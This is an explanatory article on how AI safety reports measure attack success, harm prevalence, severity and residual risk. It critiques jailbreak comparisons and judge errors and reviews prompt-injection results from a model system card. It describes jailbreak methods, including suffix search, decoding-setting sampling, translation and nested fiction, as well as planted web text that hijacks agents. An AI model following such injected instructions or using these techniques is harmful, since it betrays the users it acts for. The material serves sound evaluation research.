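# Attack success, harm prevalence, severity and residual risk in AI safety reporting

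## The four quantities and how they relate

AI safety reporting means publishing what tests and monitoring show about the dangers of an AI model. Developers do most of it, typically in a system card, the report on safety tests that accompanies a model's release. Academic groups and public institutes also publish results. Many results are percentages, and a reader who finds 20% in one document and 0.05% in another will naturally compare them.

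That comparison often fails because the percentages measure different things. An attack success rate is the share of an attacker's goals or attempts that succeed in a test. Prevalence is the share of real use in which a defined bad outcome occurs. Severity is how bad a harm is if it occurs. Residual risk is the risk, combining probability and severity, that remains after the developer has applied its safeguards. Safeguards are measures inside or outside the model that prevent, detect or limit harm. A product can look good on one of these measures and bad on another.

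### From an attempt to a harm

Two kinds of attack recur in safety reports. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and writes an input that gets the model to comply with a request it should refuse. Testers start with a plain harmful request, then change its wording or the system's settings to try to make the model comply. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) calls the plain request the base prompt. A prompt injection targets an agent, which is a model that reads material and acts on a user's behalf. Someone hides an instruction in a web page, an email or a file, and the agent follows it as if it came from the user, who is usually the victim.

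An attack can succeed without harming anyone. Suppose someone asks a model to help build a phishing website, an attack goal that Chouldechova and colleagues use as an example. The asker may try several wordings, and each is an attempt. An attempt succeeds if the response contains the forbidden help. To cause harm, the asker must then put the site online and lure people to it, which is harmful use. Realised harm is damage that happened to someone, as opposed to an output or action that could have caused it. Here, it occurs only when a visitor types in a password and loses money. Severity is the size of that loss, which may be twenty pounds or a life's savings.

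Cases drop out at every step because the model refuses, the help turns out to be useless, the asker loses interest, or a hosting company takes the site down. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) outlines a similar path for ransomware, in which criminal groups use AI to collect the email addresses of small firms, generate malware and write convincing messages. Each step takes them less skill and time, and the firms lose more money.

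The attack success rate covers only the step from attempt to success. Prevalence counts the cases that reach a chosen point in real use, usually the bad output or action, including cases with no attacker, such as dangerous medical advice given to someone who asked in good faith. Severity measures how bad the resulting harm is. Residual risk covers the whole path from attempt to harm, with the safeguards running. No attack test covers the step from a successful output to harmful use, so anyone stating a residual risk has to estimate that step from other evidence. Ziosi and colleagues mention usage data, incident reports and uplift studies, which measure how much an AI system adds to people's ability to cause harm.

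| Quantity | Unit | Denominator | Where the inputs come from | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Attack goals, or attempts, that succeed | All goals, or attempts, in the test | Testers choose the goals, the attacker and the budget; a judge scores the responses | If someone attacks in this way, how often does it work? |
| Prevalence | Turns, conversations, users or views with a defined bad outcome | All turns, conversations, users or views in the period | Users supply the traffic; reviewers or software label it | How often does this happen in real use? |
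| Severity | The harm in one case, on a scale | None, until someone reports a "severe share", which is a fraction of all failures | Experts, or a written scale that people or models apply | If it happens, how bad is it? |
| Residual risk | The harm still to expect, by probability and severity | None; it needs a stated period, population and set of safeguards | Estimates of everything above, plus the number of attackers and the strength of the safeguards | How much danger do the safeguards leave? |

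### Attack success

Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the attack success rate is a fraction of attack goals, though its name suggests a fraction of attacks. A goal is one harmful request or scenario that the attacker may pursue over many attempts. Some reports count attempts instead, and the two rates can differ widely. Suppose a test has 100 goals with 50 attempts at each, and 150 of the 5,000 attempts succeed, spread over 60 of the goals. The rate is 60% by goal and 3% by attempt. Both figures are correct, but either is nearly useless to a reader who does not know whether the denominator is goals or attempts.

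A test also needs a judge to decide what counts as a success. The judge may be a person, a rule that searches for certain words, or another AI model. Testers may really care about whether an expert would find that a response breaks the developer's policy, but they generally can't get that verdict while the test runs, so they use the judge as a substitute, often a poor one. A precise criterion can also be irrelevant to safety. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a test that counts a response as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". Anyone could score this test without error, but the score would not measure safety.

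Even a perfect judge scores only the attacks in the test, while the testers want to know how often such attacks would succeed across all the goals and conditions they have in mind. Statisticians call the rate the testers want to know the estimand and the rate they measure the estimate. Chouldechova and colleagues explain the difference with a drug trial. Suppose 65% of the patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard one. Those figures describe only the patients in the trial. We have to infer from them that the new treatment keeps more people alive in general. Calling it the better treatment is a further judgement, which side effects or cost might overturn. Someone who calls one model safer than another because 2% of the attacks on it succeeded, against 20% on the other, takes both of those steps, usually without noticing.

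To define an estimand, testers need a threat model, which states who attacks, with what goals, resources and access, and what counts as success. Chouldechova and colleagues formalize this as a success criterion, a probability distribution over harmful requests, and a set of conditions on the attacker. Those conditions should include the attack budget, which is the attempts, turns, compute, money, expert hours and access the attacker may use. A 2% success rate would be alarming if the attackers were curious amateurs with ten minutes each, but fairly reassuring if they were a paid team with a month.

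A low rate can also mean that the model refuses too much. The Stanford AIMS Lab notes in the textbook chapter *Application* that a model will score well on a test that measures only refusals if it refuses to discuss any sensitive topic, including legitimate ones.

### Prevalence

An attack success rate is conditional on an attack. It doesn't measure how many people attack, or how often the model fails without an attack. Prevalence covers both, and the clearest public definitions of it come from social media. Meta defines it as the share of all content views that are views of content that breaks its rules. For bullying and harassment, Meta's *Q3 One Pager* (2022) reports a prevalence of 0.08% on Facebook, or 8 views in every 10,000, and 0.04% to 0.05% on Instagram. Counting views makes sense here because a cruel post does more damage when more people see it.

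Facebook (2019) chose the measure because it captures exposure whatever the reason for it, including exposure to content that no one detected or reported. Other figures can make a company look better than it is by leaving out such content. In 2021, Facebook's proactive rate for hate speech, the share of removed material that its own systems found before a user reported it, was above 97%. Facebook (2021) conceded that this rate does not show what the company misses.

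For a chatbot, the natural units are turns, conversations or users, and the choice of unit changes the result. If 1,000 users have 20 conversations each and 20 of those 20,000 conversations are harmful, prevalence by conversation is 0.1%. Prevalence by user is 2% if each harmful conversation involved a different user, and 0.1% if they all involved the same one.

Measuring prevalence requires a judge, just as an attack test does, because someone must label the traffic. In *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta announced that it is bringing in AI tools to help with this measurement and that its next reports will reflect them. If the figures jump then, the cause could be the new judge rather than a change in what people see.

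Prevalence is also measured with safeguards already in place. Engadget reported in *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* that the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06%–0.07% at the end of 2024 to 0.09% in the first quarter of 2025. Meta attributed the rise both to more sharing of such content and to its own efforts to reduce enforcement mistakes. Prevalence therefore depends on both user behaviour and the company's enforcement, and the figure alone does not separate the two.

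### Severity and residual risk in engineering standards

A prevalence figure gives a mild insult and a credible death threat the same weight. In Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018), the company's head of data analytics accounts for this difference by defining total impact as the views of violating content times the impact of each view. The post says that views are relatively easy to count but impact is much harder to gauge.

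Safety engineers made the same separation in their standards. *Safety aspects* (ISO/IEC, 2014), a guide from two international standards bodies that engineers call Guide 51, defines harm as "injury or damage to the health of people", or "damage to property or the environment". Risk is the "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm", and residual risk is "risk remaining after risk reduction measures have been implemented". Guide 51 uses the word severity without defining it, but Guide 63, the companion guide for medical devices, defines it as a "measure of the possible consequences of a hazard" (ISO/IEC, 2019), where a hazard is any potential source of harm.

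ISO 14971 (*Medical devices*, 2019), the risk standard for medical devices, defines harm and risk in the same words as Guide 51. Its definition of residual risk has "risk control" where Guide 51 has "risk reduction". The Johner Institute, which explains the standard to manufacturers, quotes its definition of severity, which has the same wording as Guide 63. The word "possible" in that definition is useful for AI because it lets an assessor grade a model's response by what could follow from it, even though the response never left the test and hurt nobody.

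The standards also break the probability of harm into parts. In Guide 51, it depends on exposure to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. Guide 63 separates the probability that a chain of events leads to a hazardous situation from the probability that the situation leads to harm. A successful attack on a model is at most the hazardous situation. Guide 63 lists software failures among the causes whose probability can be hard to estimate. Under the guide, an assessor who can estimate only one of the two probabilities can take the cautious course of setting the other to 1. When nobody can estimate the probability of harm at all, the assessor usually has to rely on severity alone.

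Readers of AI reports often apply the rule of 1 without knowing it, by treating every successful attack as a harm. This is defensible as caution and gives an upper bound on the harm from the attacks in the test, but it is a poor forecast of how much harm will occur.

Residual risk is rarely expressed as a single number. Ziosi and colleagues describe several formats that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI accepts: a word such as "moderate", a pairing such as "unlikely" with "high" impact, or a range of probabilities paired with a range of monetary amounts. They add that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision. According to Guide 51, every product carries some residual risk, so the target is not zero. Safety means freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and society's values determine what is tolerable.

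### Where AI usage departs from the standards

Of these terms, "harm" has the least settled meaning. Chouldechova and colleagues observe that most jailbreak studies equate safety with refusing harmful requests. A response that complies therefore counts as a safety failure, even though it has injured no one. Under Guide 51, such a response is a hazard, or perhaps a hazardous event, defined as an "event that can cause harm". AI researchers also use the word more broadly than the guide, which covers harm to health, property and the environment. Ziosi and colleagues include discrimination, privacy violations, manipulation and the erosion of trust among the harms of advanced AI, and find that some of these resist clear estimates of any kind.

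ISO 31000, ISO's general standard for organisations, defines risk differently from Guide 51. It treats risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes opportunities as well as losses. Ziosi and colleagues prioritise the Guide 51 definition for advanced AI because the aim there is to protect people. That definition also fits statements about the risk that remains after safeguards are applied.

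In cybersecurity, a "threat model" describes the dangers to a system, but Ziosi and colleagues warn that in AI risk management the term sometimes refers to the dangers the system poses, including its consequences for society at large. Jailbreak and prompt-injection tests follow the cybersecurity sense, since they involve an attacker targeting the model. A developer's account of how its model might help someone build a weapon follows the AI risk management sense.

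The departure with the largest practical effect is in how companies decide what risk is acceptable. ISO/IEC ask for a tolerable level of risk in terms of both probability and severity. According to Ziosi and colleagues, AI companies currently rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger a response once a model reaches them. Some companies halt a release at a threshold, others move to stricter safeguards, and many leave out the safety margin that regulators ask for. A capability threshold is based on what a model could help someone do, and doesn't account for how many people would try or how often the safeguards would stop them. A model can therefore be below a threshold without anyone having estimated its residual risk.

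### Two invented products

Two hypothetical products, A and B, each handle 10 million conversations a month, including 1,000 in which an attacker pursues a single goal. On A, attackers achieve 20% of their goals, or 200, and a tenth of those successes (20) are severe. A never fails in ordinary use, and later checks, such as a reviewer who blocks suspicious transactions, stop 95% of the severe cases. On B, attackers achieve only 2% of their goals, or 20, and a tenth of those successes (2) are severe. But B also fails in 5,000 ordinary conversations, always in minor ways, and has no later checks. In this example, every severe case that isn't stopped causes one severe harm, and A's checks don't stop minor cases.

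| Measure | Product A | Product B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 200 of 1,000 goals: 20% | 20 of 1,000 goals: 2% | B |
| Prevalence of failures | 200 in 10 million conversations: 2 per 100,000 | 5,020 in 10 million conversations: 50.2 per 100,000 | A |
| Severe share of failures | 20 of 200: 10% | 2 of 5,020: 0.04% | B |
| Severe harms left after checks | 1 | 2 | A |

The order reverses between the top two rows because attacks are rare. They make up one conversation in 10,000, so even a 20% success rate adds little to prevalence, far less than B's ordinary failures do. If attackers on A pursued 10,000 goals instead of 1,000 with the same skill, A's prevalence would rise tenfold, but its attack success rate would stay at 20%.

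Severe failures make up a tiny share of B's failures only because B has so many minor ones. Fixing all 5,000 minor failures would raise that share from 0.04% to 10%, the same as A's, even though it would make B a better product.

After the checks, A leaves 1 severe case and 180 minor ones, while B leaves 2 severe and 5,018 minor, so A is better however one weighs minor harm against severe. These are averages, and chance could easily reverse the difference in severe cases in any single month. Without its checks, A would leave 20 severe cases and 180 minor ones. It would then be worse than B for anyone who thinks one severe harm is at least as bad as 269 minor ones, and better otherwise.

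The ranking on severe harm therefore depends on how well A's checks work. At 95%, A leaves one severe case a month. At 90%, the products tie at two each, and at 85%, A leaves three. A test of attacks on the model alone would give A the same 20% in all three cases.

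## Comparing two jailbreak methods: what an attack success rate measures

The 20% and 2% in the example above were comparable because both products faced the same attackers, the same number of goals and the same rule for success. Published attack success rates often come from tests that differ on these points. In a 2025 position paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Chouldechova and colleagues take their main example from a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues. Huang's team compared their own jailbreak method, Generation Exploitation, with an established one, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), on Meta's open model Llama 2 13B Chat. They reported success rates of 0.89 for Generation Exploitation and 0.31 for GCG, and concluded that their method was more effective.

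### One response against 392

GCG searches for a string of characters that makes a model more likely to comply with a harmful request when added to the end of it. For each goal, Huang's team ran 500 steps of this search, added the final string to the request and generated one response. The goal counted as met if the judge passed that response.

Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the decoding settings, which control how the model chooses each next word. One such setting is temperature, which controls how random the choice is. The team drew 8 responses under each of 49 combinations of settings, or 392 responses per goal. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the judge evaluated only that one. Chouldechova and colleagues found in their own runs that this selection step lowers the success rate only modestly compared with judging every response. They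 therefore simplify by treating a goal as met if the judge counts any of the 392 responses as a success.

Both estimands are defined for a goal drawn at random from the harmful requests of interest. Let J(R) be 1 if the judge passes response R and 0 otherwise. We assume for now that the judge is always right.

GCG: α = Pr[ J(R) = 1 ], where R is the single response.

Generation Exploitation: α = Pr[ max( J(R₁), J(R₂), …, J(R₃₉₂) ) = 1 ].

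The maximum is 1 if any response passes, so Generation Exploitation's figure is a best-of-392 rate, the chance that at least one of 392 responses succeeds. GCG's figure is a one-shot rate, the chance that a single response succeeds. Chouldechova and colleagues say comparing the two rates is like comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one.

Readers can rarely spot the mismatch from the labels. Many papers define their success rate ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the code they release. Chouldechova and colleagues call the best-of-K rate "Top-1", but the developers of the GPTFuzzer jailbreak use it for the success rate of the single best prompt template across all goals.

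### What repetition adds by itself

Suppose each response to a goal succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One response fails with probability 1 − p, and K responses all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^K.

If each response has a 1% chance of meeting the attacker's goal (p = 0.01) and the attacker samples 392 responses (K = 392), the chance that every response fails is (0.99)^392, or about 0.02. The attack success rate is therefore 98%, compared with 1% for a single response, even though the model is equally resistant in both cases.

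| Chance per response | 1 response | 50 responses | 100 responses | 392 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 5% | 10% | 32% |
| 1% | 1% | 39% | 63% | 98% |
| 10% | 10% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

GCG's published 31% success rate is an average over goals with one response each, so it doesn't show how often GCG would succeed with more attempts. If every goal had a 31% chance per response, six responses per goal would raise GCG's success rate to 89%, the same as the other method's. But if GCG always worked on 31% of the goals and never on the rest, its rate would stay at 31% even with a thousand responses per goal.

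Chouldechova and colleagues saw this in their replication. They took the 100 requests from the original study and drew 49 responses to each request under each of the 49 settings. On the 13B chat model, the one-shot rate stayed near 0.2 under almost every setting, while the best-of-49 rate climbed with temperature. More randomness lowered the chance of success on many goals but raised it on others from practically zero to slightly above zero. These changes cancelled out in the one-shot average, but they raised the best-of-49 rate because repeated tries can succeed on a goal that has even a small chance of success. Most of the apparent effect of the decoding settings therefore came from counting the best of many tries. The result was less clear on the smaller 7B chat model, where the one-shot rate also rose noticeably with temperature.

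In 2024, Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models. They allowed roughly 50 tries per goal with each method, but their baseline without a jailbreak asked only once. Chouldechova and colleagues then sent the same 160 requests, without a jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B Chat and drew 50 responses to each at a temperature of 2.0. At least one response passed the judge for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88% on that model, and most of the others had scored below 60%.

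We should treat the 0.83 with some care. It comes from a different judge than the 0.88, though the team expects the two judges to mostly agree. The temperature of 2.0 is also very high, and many of the 160 requests are not harmful. But the figure is good enough to show that asking once is too weak a baseline for a method that gets 50 tries. A paper that reports a best-of-K rate for a new jailbreak should show that the method beats K repetitions of the plain request. For Huang's study, a fairer comparison would have counted a GCG goal as met if any of 392 strings from the 500 search steps worked.

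A best-of-392 rate can still be the right measure. An attacker who can retry freely and tell a useful answer from nonsense needs only one success, so best-of-K is the natural quantity to estimate for that attacker. If the provider closes an account after the first suspicious request, the one-shot rate is more relevant. The threat model determines which rate to use, and the same rate should be used for both methods.

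### Two conditions for a comparison

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions that together justify comparing success rates. Conceptual coherence requires that, if we knew both estimands exactly, we could learn something about the safety of the systems or the strength of the attacks from the difference between them. Measurement validity requires the measured rates to be accurate estimates of those estimands. The comparison of Generation Exploitation with GCG lacks conceptual coherence, so adding more goals to the test would not justify it.

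Both conditions depend on the three parts of the threat model, and the test uses a stand-in for each part. The judge stands in for the success criterion, the list of test requests for the distribution of goals, and the attack procedure for the conditions on the attacker. Two rates are coherent if their threat models match and the testers combine attempts into a verdict in the same way. They are valid if the stand-ins represent the parts of the threat model well.

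Attack success rates can measure different things even when the number of tries is the same. Some studies tune an attack on the model they test, while others tune it on one model and transfer it to another. Some write a new prompt for each goal, and others look for one prompt that works on all of them. Comparisons between kinds of harm have a similar weakness, because nobody calibrates difficulty across categories. If a model fails on more requests about adult content than about hate speech, the adult-content requests may simply have been easier to get past the model. The comparison is meaningful when both sets of requests come from real traffic, because it then shows how the model handles the requests people actually send.

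Shared benchmarks such as HarmBench and JailbreakBench fix many of these choices in advance. That helps, but Chouldechova and colleagues argue that standardized procedures cannot guarantee a valid comparison. The shared requests may be poorly chosen, and the same judge may make different mistakes on different models.

### Requests that are not harmful

Chu's study used 160 requests, ten in each of 16 categories of prohibited use. When asked once without a jailbreak, these requests succeeded 31% to 52% of the time, depending on the model, and up to 94% of the time in some categories. Rates this high mean that either the models were remarkably unsafe or something was wrong with the requests.

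Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and concluded that many were harmless. One, in the adult-content category, asks how the subscription model of adult websites works, and answering it would not break a provider's rules on any reasonable reading. They also checked all ten requests in the political category against OpenAI's usage policy. Complying with one would clearly break the policy, complying with two clearly would not, and seven were borderline, often because the request asks whether the model *can* do something instead of telling it to do it. Llama 3, whose answers Chu's team had published as examples, refused the one request that would clearly break the policy.

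Chu's team reported that jailbreaks in this category succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, even though OpenAI explicitly banned political activities. With requests like these, the success rate is weak evidence of whether the models uphold the ban. A better judge or a larger sample would not have helped, because the problem was the questions.

### How judge errors distort a rate

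Now drop the assumption that the judge is always right. Let α be the true success rate. Of the responses that truly succeed, the judge passes a share called the true positive rate (TPR). Of those that truly fail, it wrongly passes a share called the false positive rate (FPR). True successes make up α of all responses and true failures 1 − α, so the expected measured rate is

E(ASR) = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α).

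In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, systems A and B have the same true rate of 0.5, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates are nonetheless 0.46 for A and 0.60 for B. The judge errs in different directions on the two systems, and we can work the error rates out from the figures given:

| | TPR | FPR | Calculation | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 | 0.46 |
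| System B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 | 0.60 |

A reader would conclude that A is safer, though the only difference is how accurately the judge grades each system's answers. Reporting that the judge is "80% accurate" does not reveal this difference.

Whether the measured rate is too high or too low depends on the true rate, α. False alarms add FPR · (1 − α) to the measured rate and misses subtract (1 − TPR) · α, so the two balance when α equals FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR). Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that an imperfect judge overstates rates below this point and understates rates above it. The balance point is 0.4 for system A and 0.75 for system B, so a true rate of 0.5 is understated for A and overstated for B. Well-defended models have true rates far below both points. With a true rate of 1%, the measured rate would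 be about 17% with the judge's error rates for A and 31% with those for B, and nearly all of the reported successes would be false alarms.

### Correcting a measured rate

Anyone who knows the judge's error rates can solve the equation for α:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For system A this gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.5, and for system B (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.5. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect screening test. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the same formula for AI judges, provided that TPR exceeds FPR, meaning the judge does better than guessing.

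People have to estimate the judge's error rates by labelling a sample of responses that the judge has also scored. Lee and colleagues work through a case with B's error rates and a measured rate of 0.3, which is the rate a judge with those error rates would give a model that never fails. They need about 200 labelled responses to narrow the uncertainty range for the corrected rate to less than ten percentage points.

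The correction can also increase the error. It divides by TPR − FPR, which is small for a weak judge, so small mistakes in the estimated error rates are magnified. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns against estimating the error rates once and applying them to every model. If testers used the averages of 0.83 and 0.23 for both systems A and B, they would "correct" A to 0.38 and B to 0.62, and the false gap between two equal systems would grow from 14 points to 23. In Fiedler's test on biology exam questions, a shared correction made the more accurate of two models look clearly worse. Testers therefore need labelled responses from each model they compare, and from each attack if the attacks produce different kinds of answer.

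The formula also cannot help when the judge reports no successes. A measured 0% may mean that no attack succeeded or that the judge missed every success. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges that monitor transaction agents, concludes that without human labels a reported 0% puts no upper limit on the true rate.

Repeated sampling compounds the problem, because each additional response is another one the judge could wrongly mark as successful. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) considers a judge that makes this mistake on only 1% of failed responses. If its mistakes are independent, then over 50 tries it will mark at least one response as successful for 39.5% of goals, even if the model never gives any real help. The formula is again 1 − (1 − p)^K, but p is now the judge's false-positive rate instead of the attacker's success rate per try.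 A judge that seems very accurate on single responses can therefore be useless for measuring a best-of-50 success rate.

### Eight attacks under three judges

Nguyen and colleagues tested how much these choices matter. They ran eight jailbreak methods against three small open models (Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B), using 50 harmful requests from the public benchmark AdvBench. That gives 150 combinations of request and model for each method.

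Three judges scored the results. The simplest is a keyword rule, which counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. Another is a classifier that Huang's team had trained on human preferences between pairs of answers. The judge with the most strictly worded criteria is a larger model, Qwen3 30B, which uses instructions from an earlier benchmark called StrongREJECT. It checks whether the response refuses and how specific and convincing it is.

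| Attack | Keyword rule | Classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Nested fictional scenario | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

The translation attack scored 144 successes out of 150 under the keyword rule and 4 under the Qwen3 judge. It ranked first of the eight attacks under the keyword rule and the classifier, and last under the Qwen3 judge. The team read the 50 final responses from Vicuna and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. The keyword rule counts these responses as successes because they contain no refusal, although they give an attacker no new information.

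The judges respond to different features of an answer, so strictness alone doesn't explain their different counts. For the fictional scenario, the classifier found no successes and the Qwen3 judge found 56. Without independent human labels, nobody can tell which judge was wrong in a given case.

Changing the attack budget also reversed a ranking. On Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request reached 64% under the Qwen3 judge, using five separate searches and up to 25 responses per goal. The fictional scenario reached 32% with one response. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed each method at most five responses, the fictional scenario rose to 66% and rewriting fell to 16%. The drop for rewriting can't be attributed to the response limit alone, because that attack also went from five starting points to one. The scenario's rise fits the earlier arithmetic. If every goal had had the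 same 32% chance, five tries would have given about 85%, so the observed 66% suggests that some goals were much harder than others.

The team repeated the test without a jailbreak at a temperature of 0.8, the default in the popular software Ollama. When asked once, Llama 2 gave no successes under any of the judges. After 100 responses to each of the 50 requests, the success rate was 100% under the keyword rule, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the Qwen3 judge. One of the researchers read the responses informally and estimated about 42%. These results remove much of the concern about the unusual temperature used to get the 0.83. Some of the added successes were incoherent text, but the manual estimate suggests that many were real. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence that a model will keep refusing. If all the requests were equally hard, a 0.7% chance of success per response would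 be enough to produce a 50% rate over 100 tries.

Nguyen and colleagues state most of the study's limits. The models are small, and Llama 2 and Vicuna date from 2023, so the percentages are not evidence about current commercial systems. The team did not repeat the complete experiment and claims no statistical significance. Nobody validated the Qwen3 judge for this task. Two of the attacks, including persuasive rewording, which came first under that judge, also used Qwen3 to write or select prompts. The study still supports the narrower finding that changing the judge or the budget can reverse the order of two attacks.

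### How far to trust the judge

Similar instability appears with newer models. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) examined Garak, a widely used program that runs batches of known attacks against a model and reports success rates. They ran 25 categories of attack on three models, including GPT-5-mini, and scored each response twice, once with Garak's own judges, which are mostly keyword and pattern rules, and once with an AI judge. The two sets of verdicts differed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories and on more than half in six. In one category, which tests whether a model goes along with false claims, they differed on 97%.

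Garak's built-in rules agreed with a separate AI verifier 72% of the time, and the AI judge agreed with it 89% of the time. The verifier is also fallible, and matched one human annotator, the paper's first author, on 93% of 200 responses. The built-in rules did better than the AI judge in four of the 22 unstable categories.

Changing the judge can also reverse a ranking of models, which matters more to someone choosing a product. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a 2024 jailbreak study by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet.

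*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) audited AI judges using 6,642 human labels. The researchers attacked four open models and kept only the responses that one AI judge had flagged as harmful. The human labellers agreed with that judge on 1,437 of them, or 22%. Four other judges then scored a subset that was half harmful and half harmless, and most did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. On requests without a jailbreak, for example, one judge was right 45% of the time on one model's answers and 58% on another's.

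These figures come from a sample that leaves out every response the first judge scored as safe, so they don't mean that judges guess at random across a whole test. Responses scored as safe make up the great majority in tests of this kind, and the researchers expect that people would mostly score them as safe too. But an attack success rate counts flagged responses, so errors among those distort it most. These errors favour attacks that generate many responses and keep the one the judge rates most harmful. In one comparison, such an attack ranked first on the raw figures but last after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged responses that people confirmed. This adjustment removes false alarms but doesn't restore successes that the judge missed.

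Trusting the agreement of several judges doesn't solve the problem either, because on some requests in the audit the judges were almost unanimous and consistently wrong. *HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) finds that AI judges share the mistake of overrating answers that agree to help but contain nothing useful. Yang's team tested nearly 20 existing judges and scoring methods on whether they rank harmful answers above harmless ones, and the best scored 0.823 out of 1. Two old measures of overlap with a reference text did better than the AI judges.

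### What a single success proves

If someone gets a model to give dangerous help even once, the developer has something to fix. A security tester might therefore argue that finding out whether the attack works 3% or 30% of the time can wait, and Chouldechova and colleagues accept this. Much red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its faults, shows that failures exist without measuring anything. It turns up examples, including kinds of failure that nobody had thought to look for. Chouldechova and colleagues criticize only comparisons of attack success rates.

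The reply is right that one success refutes a claim that the model never gives a certain kind of help, and that it shows the developer where to start. Generation Exploitation was valuable in this way whatever its true rate, because it showed that changing the decoding settings can be enough to get past a model's refusals. A success found in 392 tries is as valid an existence proof as one found in a single try, because the number of tries reflects only how hard the success was to find.

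A single success is evidence of danger only if the response gives real help, not just a translation of the request or an empty promise. Someone with the relevant knowledge should therefore read the response before anyone relies on it. This takes far less work than validating a judge across thousands of responses, so a single success is more reliable evidence for a narrow claim than a success rate is. It cannot support a ranking, because testers with enough tries may find one real success on each of two models even if an attacker would need three attempts on one and three thousand on the other.

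## Prompt injection results for Claude Opus 5: attempts, scenarios and uncertainty

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July 2026, reports prompt injection results for coding, computer use (where the agent works through a graphical screen) and web browsing. In each setting, Anthropic ran attacks against a fixed list of scenarios. A scenario combines an ordinary task with a harmful action that a hidden instruction is meant to trigger, so it corresponds to an attack goal. The tables show the percentage of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

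### Coding: 0.56% of attempts, 13 of 40 scenarios

The coding test used Shade, an automated attack tool from the security company Gray Swan. Shade made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, or 8,000 in total, against each version of a model. Anthropic ran most models with and without "thinking", the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. It also ran each version with and without probes, which inspect the material an agent retrieves and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction.

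| Model | Thinking | Attempts, no probes | Scenarios, no probes | Attempts, probes | Scenarios, probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | On | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | Off | 0.41% | 8 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Opus 4.8 | On | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 2.09% | 15 of 40 |
| Opus 4.8 | Off | 17.44% | 38 of 40 | 4.11% | 26 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | On | 0.31% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |
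| Sonnet 5 | Off | 0.29% | 6 of 40 | 0.13% | 5 of 40 |
| Mythos 5 | On | 0.45% | 8 of 40 | 0.41% | 11 of 40 |

In the top row, 0.56% of 8,000 attempts is about 45 successes. These occurred in 13 scenarios, an average of about 3.5 per scenario. In each of the other 27 scenarios, all 200 attempts failed.

The attempt rate measures how often attempts like these succeed, so it is useful for assessing the risk from an attacker who plants a text on a public web page and waits for agents to read it. If 100,000 agents each read one such text and the test were a fair guide, about 560 would follow the hidden instruction. The scenario rate measures the share of these tasks in which an attacker succeeds at least once in 200 tries. It is more useful when the attacker has chosen a particular target and needs only one success.

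The 0.56% figure may be far too low for the planted text, because it averages over every attempt Shade made, including the poor ones. A sensible attacker would test many texts privately and publish the best. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) reran successful attacks against the same models. On the Claude and GPT models of late 2025, at least half of the attacks worked again.

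The choice of unit also changes how large an improvement looks. From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, with thinking on and no probes, the share of attempts that succeeded fell by 92%, while the number of broken scenarios fell by 43%, from 23 to 13. Many scenarios became much harder to break but could still be broken within 200 tries, so the drop in the attempt success rate overstates the improvement against a persistent attacker.

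Shade could optimise its attacks on the test scenarios themselves and had many tries at each, which raises the success rates. Anthropic points out that real attackers typically have neither advantage. But Shade had practised on an earlier set of models before Anthropic tested the latest ones with it, and an attacker who practised on Opus 5 itself might succeed more often. Anthropic doesn't name the earlier models, but if Opus 4.8 was among them, part of Opus 5's improvement over it would reflect that Shade had less practice on Opus 5. When Anthropic published the card, it was still setting up the bug bounty for Opus 5, in which outsiders attack the model directly.

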